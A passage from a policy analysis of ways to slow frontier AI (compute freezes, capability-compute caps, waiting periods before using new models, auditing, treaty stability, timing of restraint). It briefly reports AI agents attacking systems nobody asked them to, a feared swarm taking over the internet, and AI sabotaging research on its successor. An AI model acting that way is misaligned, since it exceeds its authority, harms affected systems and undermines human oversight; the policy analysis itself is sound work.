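The cap is a percentage, so the compute it allows grows with the company's total. At recent growth rates, capabilities compute would return to its old level within a year to 18 months, and by the reasoning above, the delay could not be longer than that. An estimate of about a year is therefore close to the longest delay this cap could cause while compute keeps growing.

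A growth freeze would remove this limit, because 15% of a fixed total is also fixed. A cap on the amount of research compute would do the same. felipecalerof prefers such a hard cap to data centre moratoriums, six-month pauses in training and taxes on AI use, all of which he considers unattractive on their own.

Larsen and Dean call a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to set up something more durable, such as Plan A.

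#### Checking what the chips are doing

A freeze is easier to verify than a cap because an inspector can count chips or look at a building site, while checking a cap requires knowing what the chips are running. Larsen and Dean propose that each company log every job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long. The company would then sort the jobs into capabilities and other work and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check.

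The sorting is the scheme's weak point. Larsen and Dean admit they can't define capabilities research precisely. A company could also move work to chips it rents elsewhere, or train on data from its customers' use of its models. Larsen and Dean judge the basic version of their scheme too weak to verify a slowdown when companies have strong reasons to cheat, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%, which is 40% more compute than the law allowed.

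Restricting the capabilities share also differs from requiring more safety research. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that if a company takes the extra safety compute from its customers, its capabilities research is unaffected and no milestone arrives later. Requiring more safety research could still be worthwhile, since using customers' compute for safety early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in Gan's baseline.

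### Waiting before using a new model

AI companies use their best models to help build the next ones. A waiting period would slow this process without taking away any chips. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that companies wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

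*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest model of the period after AC to simulate a required wait before each new AI model can be used. A 60-day wait delayed ASI by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays were modest because researchers carried on with the best AI model already in use, which was only slightly behind the new one.

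The delay is still longer than the wait, because the rule applies to every new model. Researchers with an older assistant take longer to build the next model, which then has to wait too. Each day of waiting added 2.6 days of delay under the 14-day rule and 2.1 under the 60-day rule. One likely reason is that a longer wait slows progress more, so a model of a given age is less out of date.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports similar estimates for earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days from January 2027 would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and Top-Expert-Dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months. Shortening the wait to 14 days would reduce these delays to about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of wide distributions, and they generously assume that the rule covers every small improvement. Amodei's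 wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might use a series of slightly better models without waiting for any of them.

Careful drafting could close that gap. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so that small improvements add up. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. Companies could keep training the model during the wait. Blocking training too, annawang argues, would encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing, and unused algorithms would build up.

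Delaying the training run slows progress even less if research continues. Lifland estimates that postponing the main training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Researchers would spend the six weeks improving their algorithms and then train a better model.

### Which measure acts first

*Comparing AI R&D Compute Caps and Deployment Lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, compares caps on AI R&D compute with rules on which models companies may use for research. Such a rule can require models to be a certain number of months old or ban any model above a fixed level of capability. A cap slows progress immediately, while the benefits of these rules come mostly in the long term. The forecasters think caps are about as good as these rules or slightly better, but would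 ideally combine the two. They say they could easily change their minds.

Research needs compute at every stage, so a compute cap slows progress from the first day. Having to use older models slows it much only if new models are far better at research, which happens when AI does most of the work and improves quickly. The AI Futures Project found that making companies use nine-month-old models would slow progress less than its compute limits at low levels of capability and more at high ones. The group thinks gaining time is more valuable at high levels, because progress is riskier there and AI systems can help more with safety research.

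Another advantage of rules on models is that they delay the point at which an AI could sabotage the research that produces its successor. They also do little harm if AI never speeds up research much, which gives people who doubt that speedup less reason to object. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a different kind of conditional restriction, under which companies would have to move resources out of automated AI research only once that research crossed a set threshold of risk. Such a trigger can work for a measure that takes effect immediately, but a growth freeze that waited for it would come too late.

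| Measure | What it restricts | How soon it acts | Estimated delay | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth freeze from 2027 | New compute | Builds up over years | AC about 9 years later | AC was due in early 2030 |
| Growth freeze from 2029 | New compute | Builds up over years | AC 1 year later, ASI over 3 | AC was due in early 2030 |
| Tenfold cut, then a freeze | Existing R&D compute | At once | Progress about 6 times slower than under a freeze | Compute never recovers |
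| 15% cap from January 2027 | Share of compute for capabilities research | At once, but total compute keeps growing | About 1 year | Auditors can tell capabilities work from other work |
| 60-day wait | Use of new models in research | Builds up as AI does more research | ASI 126 days later | Rule applies throughout the period after AC |
| 14-day wait | Use of new models in research | Builds up as AI does more research | ASI 37 days later | Same |

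The delays in the table are based on different forecasts. The nine-year delay from a 2027 freeze is based on a forecast of AC in 2030, whereas the estimate for the cap is based on AI already being close to automating its own research. If a milestone were due in July 2027, a freeze from January would delay it by between six weeks and eight months, and the cap would delay it by about a year. For milestones further away, the freeze soon causes the longer delay, because the cap's effect is limited to about 18 months.

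Nearly all of these estimates come from one family of models. The figures for the freezes, the tenfold cut and the waiting periods come from the AI Futures Model or a variant of it, and its developers also made the estimate for the cap. Gould and Bostock's estimate of four months falls within Lifland's range of 3.5 to 5, but mostly because both used the same model. If that model overestimates how much AI speeds up research, waiting periods would delay AI less than the table shows. In that case, a freeze that started now would delay it more, because the milestones would be further off.

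Gan's work is only partly independent because it takes the 18-month length of the period after AC from the AI Futures Project. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) takes the same figure from that source and uses the same takeoff model.

Evidence from outside the family is mixed. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, capability follows compute so closely that a fourfold cut would eventually delay developers by the full time they needed to regain the lost compute. Under these assumptions, the 15% cap would delay AI by a year to 18 months, slightly more than its designers estimate. But Barnett's catalogue of innovations that needed little compute suggests that researchers could still find many of the same algorithms with far fewer chips. Even so, a company that found them would have only a fraction of its old compute for training models, so a cut or a cap would slow it from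 the first day.

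## When should a freeze begin?

A cut in research compute takes effect within weeks, so a government could let compute grow for now and make the cut once AI looked dangerous. Those who favor early restraint reply that the government would then face more chips, have less time and find it harder to reach a deal with its rivals. Those who would wait think time gained now is worth much less than time gained later. Most of these arguments are about pauses in research, so they apply only partly to a freeze.

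### The case for starting now

Lifland writes that the AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to agree on an international slowdown. Only if they failed, and China's leaders seemed determined to race, would American companies resume, as slowly as they could without losing the race. Lifland expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows.

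Besides Plan A, Lifland names a possible deal proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Its draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks AI chips and bans research towards superintelligence. MIRI thought this would be enough if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. As algorithms improve, a training run of the same size produces a more capable model, so a fixed limit becomes less effective each year.

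Both proposals would stop research, and a freeze would not. But there are separate reasons to start a freeze early. It takes years to have much effect, and developers keep every chip they installed before it began. If a government waited two years while compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, developers would have 6.8 times today's compute. Even if the government then cut that compute to a third, they would have more than twice what they have now.

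Carlsmith (2026) points out in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that governments find it much harder to monitor or prevent algorithmic research than to control chips, so any compute that escapes a limit becomes more powerful every year. Suppose a hidden site has 1% of the compute used for today's largest training runs, and its owners can get the best algorithms. They could match today's frontier once software had become 100 times as efficient. That would take about four years if efficiency tripled every year, or seven and a half if a freeze slowed algorithmic progress as in the earlier example. A freeze can't protect anyone forever, but delaying it wouldn't help, because algorithms would improve faster without it.

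### Compute growth shortens an agreement

In Gan's example of a joint pause, the follower is six months behind. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the later the follower cheats, the faster it can catch up. This limits how long the pause can last.

Let w be the number of months the cheat would need to catch up, and m the monthly rate at which inspectors would discover a secret programme. Inspections must be frequent enough to deter cheating, but cheap enough that both countries still gain from the deal:

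ξ/w ≤ m ≤ B/η

Here ξ measures the temptation to cheat, B is each country's gain from cooperating and η is the cost of monitoring. In Gan's example, ξ is 0.383, B is 1.5 and η is 27, so the deal stops being worthwhile once w falls below 6.9 months. In that example, w starts at 12 months and reaches the limit after 18.9 months.

| Version of the example | Last month in which the deal can hold |
|---|---|
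| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | At least 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has the leader's compute but is still six months behind | Never |

Plan A would pause AI progress at the level of top human experts for five years, from 2035 to 2040. The pause would need much cheaper monitoring than Gan assumes, or some other way to lengthen the response time.

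Freezing both countries' compute would be one way to keep the response time from shrinking. In Gan's equations, if compute stops growing at the start of the pause, the follower needs about 15 months to catch up, however long the pause has lasted. If growth stops only after two years, the follower needs about 6.6 months, which is just too short for the deal to hold. A late freeze would stop the response time from shrinking further but wouldn't restore the months already lost.

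Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last. The model also treats any overtaking as decisive, although in the main example the leader would still reach the final milestone first after restarting.

An agreement could also start too early. In one version, the countries judge a race to be as dangerous as in Gan's simulations, where it ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. At first the leader would rather keep waiting than restart such a race, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter anyone. Safety research makes the threat believable after six months, and the deal can then hold for only about four more months.

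### The case for waiting

felipecalerof would concentrate restraint on the critical window, just before AI becomes very dangerous. A full pause before then would hold AI at a level where there is less to learn. It would also keep people from finding out where the window is.

Amodei used to have a similar objection to pausing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time could barely act as agents or deceive anyone. He says studying their alignment risks felt like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria. He now considers current models a rich source of evidence and thinks another year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

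Two developments persuaded Amodei to slow down. First, AI has been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In September he wrote that he worried a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, we already have most of the better evidence that people wanted to wait for.

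Slowing AI also delays its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) weighs such losses for people alive today. Under many assumptions, it favours moving quickly to advanced AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when safety work may be most productive.

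felipecalerof has a further objection to stopping data centre construction, which is that it restricts ordinary use of AI as much as research. It would hold back specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and poses little risk. It would also slow the spread of weaker AI that could help institutions prepare for stronger systems.

A freeze would leave existing services running, so the loss of benefits would be small at first, but it would grow with the delay. If a freeze in 2027 postponed the Automated Coder by nine years, it would postpone many of the benefits by about as long, so supporters can't fairly count those years only as time for safety research.

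felipecalerof accepts that a full pause could still be right if harm would arrive suddenly, if there were no good warning signs, or if preparation would take so long that slowing down wasn't enough. The case for waiting is weak under those conditions because people might recognise the right moment only after it had passed.

### How much is a later month worth?

Gan's model of a single laboratory gives a way to calculate this. Without a pause the chance of catastrophe is 75%, and three-quarters of that danger, measured as cumulative hazard, comes in the last three months of the 18. Safety research during a pause builds knowledge that makes all later models safer, but the laboratory keeps running its current model, which carries some risk. The value of a short extra month is:

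value = m × A − w

Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is the danger still ahead and w is the danger of spending that month with the current model. At the start, m is 0.086, A is 1.386 and w is only 0.002, so a one-month pause is worth 0.117 and lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points. Over time, A falls and w rises. By month 16, a pause with the usual amount of safety research would do more harm than good.

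Waiting helps if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if lessons from weaker models lose their value. Gan tests both for a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its research compute to safety:

| Safety research productivity by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
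|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Only the last case gives a real reason to wait, and the gain there is three percentage points. The result depends on how much of the early knowledge lasts, which nobody has measured. Gan also assumes that half of what a laboratory learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, so the estimates may be too favourable to pauses that redirect chips badly.

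This supports an early pause only in a limited sense. Month 0 in Gan's model is the arrival of the Automated Coder, which felipecalerof might well place inside the critical window. Someone could accept every row of the table and still think a month of pause in 2023 would have been nearly worthless. Under the same formula, the value of a month years before the Automated Coder depends almost entirely on how much researchers can learn from the models they have, because nearly all the danger still lies ahead.

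### Slowing down without stopping

Amodei proposes slowing AI development but not pausing it. He rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not be built safely. His plan starts with placing outside evaluators inside each company. Democratic countries would then agree among themselves to limit the rate of progress, and an attempt at global coordination would follow. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also delayed training.

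The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, because slowing down doesn't help much if the driver doesn't know where the edge is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström calls Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models for research far too short, more like slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour than to 50.

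The comparison is persuasive if there are no warning signs. But if researchers can learn where the edge is by approaching it slowly, as felipecalerof expects, stopping too early would deprive them of that information. Lifland disagrees with Amodei because he doubts that a year or two is enough to solve alignment, even with AI doing much of the safety research, and thinks Amodei relies too little on an international agreement.

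A freeze falls between these positions. It would slow AI without stopping it, so researchers could still study models as they improve. But it would slow AI for much longer than Amodei proposes if the dangerous capabilities were several years away.

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, accepts the basic case for restraint, which is that a plan that rules out slowing down will fail if safety work needs more time than developers allow. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably use a lot of restraint as it approached very powerful AI.

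His doubts are about how governments would do it. An international body that restricted AI might concentrate power, especially if it also approved the next steps in development. To judge whether those steps were safe, member countries might have to share algorithms they wanted to keep secret. Restraint could also give authoritarian states an advantage, or provoke a political backlash without making anyone safer.

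A simple freeze avoids some of these problems because inspectors can count chips without deciding which models are safe, though somebody still has to decide when to lift the freeze. An early freeze would give governments more time to build an institution they trust, but it would also give that institution more years in which it could abuse its power.

### If rivals keep building

The United States could slow down alone for a while. In Gan's model of two countries, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress by copying the leader's methods. It has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to close a six-month gap even if the leader stops completely.

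A leader under a compute freeze would still make progress, so it could stay ahead for longer than if it stopped. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, and research capacity doubles every year. If only the leader's compute stopped growing, the follower's own research would become as fast as the leader's after about three years. If the follower started with half the leader's compute and relied on its own research, this would take only six months. The leader would still be ahead when their research speeds matched, but its lead would no longer be secure.

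How long an American freeze could safely last therefore depends on how much rivals rely on copying. Better security would lengthen that time by making copying harder. In Gan's calculations, halving the rate at which ideas spread to the follower gives the leader almost three more months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity gives the leader a little over one. A government that planned to freeze alone would have good reason to protect its companies' algorithms first.

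The timing of restraint also matters more when a rival is racing, as results from the same model show:

| Measure | Chance of catastrophe anywhere |
|---|---|
| Neither country slows down | 80% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% |
| Both countries pause for 12 months | 27% |
| Both countries pause for 24 months | 7% |
| Leader cuts research to 5% of compute and raises safety to 25% | 41% |
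| Leader must do research with older models | 87% |
| Leader slows down whenever monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 97% |

The last two measures make matters worse because they slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous. The follower then catches up, and two countries have such models at once. A pause at the start avoids this, and so does a research cut that lasts throughout.

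These figures assume that the danger ends everywhere as soon as one country finishes. If the other country still carries on, the chance of catastrophe is 94% after a one-year pause by the leader and 79% after a two-year pause by both. If the whole period lasts 36 months instead of 18, the best time for the leader to start its pause moves to month 14.8, and the chance of catastrophe is still 49%.

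A rival's participation therefore matters less for a one-year pause than for a long one. Under the model's more optimistic assumption, it lowers the risk of a one-year pause by only two percentage points, but it makes a second and third year possible. That fits the AI Futures Project's sequence of pausing and then negotiating, but only if a deal is reached before the lead runs out.

### What the disagreement turns on

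Some of the delay from an early freeze comes later. In the earlier example, half of all progress comes from training compute, and the milestone is three years away. Suppose safety research is most useful during the last year's worth of progress before the milestone.

| Policy | Years before the last stretch | Years in the last stretch | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
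| Freeze now and keep it | 7.0 | 5.4 | 12.4 |
| Freeze now and lift it after five years | 5.6 | 1.2 | 6.8 |
| Freeze when the last stretch begins | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.7 |

If governments keep the freeze in place, starting now gives them more time in both periods. Someone who wants as much time as possible then has no reason to wait, even if time in the later period is much more valuable. The only reasons to wait would be the harm from the extra delay or the danger of being overtaken.

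The comparison changes if an early freeze is lifted after five years and compute growth resumes at its old rate. Developers would then pass through the last stretch in about 15 months. A late freeze would give them 18 more months in that stretch but 43 fewer months before it, so it is better only if a month in the last stretch is worth more than about 2.4 earlier months. Amodei's remarks about 2023 suggest that it is worth more than that, while Gan's table suggests that the difference may be small once the Automated Coder has arrived.

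The time left before dangerous AI matters just as much, because a freeze delays distant milestones far more than near ones. People who expect dangerous AI in 2030 therefore have the most to gain from a freeze now. Those who expect it in 2027 have more reason to want a halt or a cut now.

Rivals limit how long a government can keep any of these promises. If the United States has to lift a freeze after three years because China is catching up, the freeze may end just before the period when people most wanted extra time. A freeze that both countries keep could last through that period, and would slow the loss of response time that threatens a later agreement.

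### A freeze now and a cut later

A government could start different measures at different times, stopping compute growth now and cutting research compute when AI reaches the last stretch. By the formula used earlier for a tenfold cut, reducing research compute to a third would make progress about 1.9 times slower than a freeze alone, or about 2.3 times slower if AI systems do the research and lose compute too.

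Without an early freeze, cutting compute to a third at the start of the last stretch and freezing it there would make that stretch last about five years. A freeze two years earlier, without a cut, would make it last roughly as long. Someone who cares only about time near the milestone would therefore not need the early freeze, if a government were sure to act on time.

Acting late would lose much of the delay, though. If the cut came six months into the last stretch, developers would already have made half of the remaining progress, and the stretch would last 2.7 years instead of five. With an early freeze in place, they would be moving at a fifth of their old speed by then. Acting just as late would shorten a ten-year stretch by less than six months.

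The best reason to combine an early freeze with a later cut is that the freeze makes the timing of the cut much less critical, and nobody knows exactly where the critical window begins. felipecalerof suggests watching how much AI raises researchers' productivity, how much compute companies devote to using AI in their own research, and how fast test scores rise. Each of these indicators could take months to measure and interpret. Because governments decide slowly, he also suggests circuit breakers that tighten limits automatically when an indicator crosses a threshold.

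Starting with a mild restriction could also make a stronger one easier to introduce. felipecalerof thinks an early, weak slowdown might be more acceptable politically, but sees a risk that a government with the power to slow AI would use it when other tools would work better. Carlsmith strongly favours at least developing the ability to slow AI, so that governments could use it if the evidence becomes more worrying. He also expects that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Counting chips and setting up inspections would be useful preparation, whatever a government then decided to do.

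The combined plan works less well if the milestone is very close. With six months left, the freeze and the cut would have to start together. A threefold cut would stretch those six months to between 14 and 32 months, depending on how past training counts and how much of the research is done by AI. Nearly all the extra time beyond a few months would come from the cut. Without the freeze, though, developers could replace the lost compute within about a year.

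If the milestone is three years away, the early freeze causes most of the delay, and a government might never need the cut. It could relax the freeze if safety research went well. The added caution would mean that people missed benefits while they waited, and that loss could be large after five or ten years.

A government acting alone should be more careful with the second step. Gan's results suggest that it could safely make an early cut and hold it steady, but that slowing sharply near the end could let a rival catch up when AI is most dangerous. The United States could begin a freeze before it had a deal with China, but it would need the deal, or a much longer lead, before relying on a late cut.
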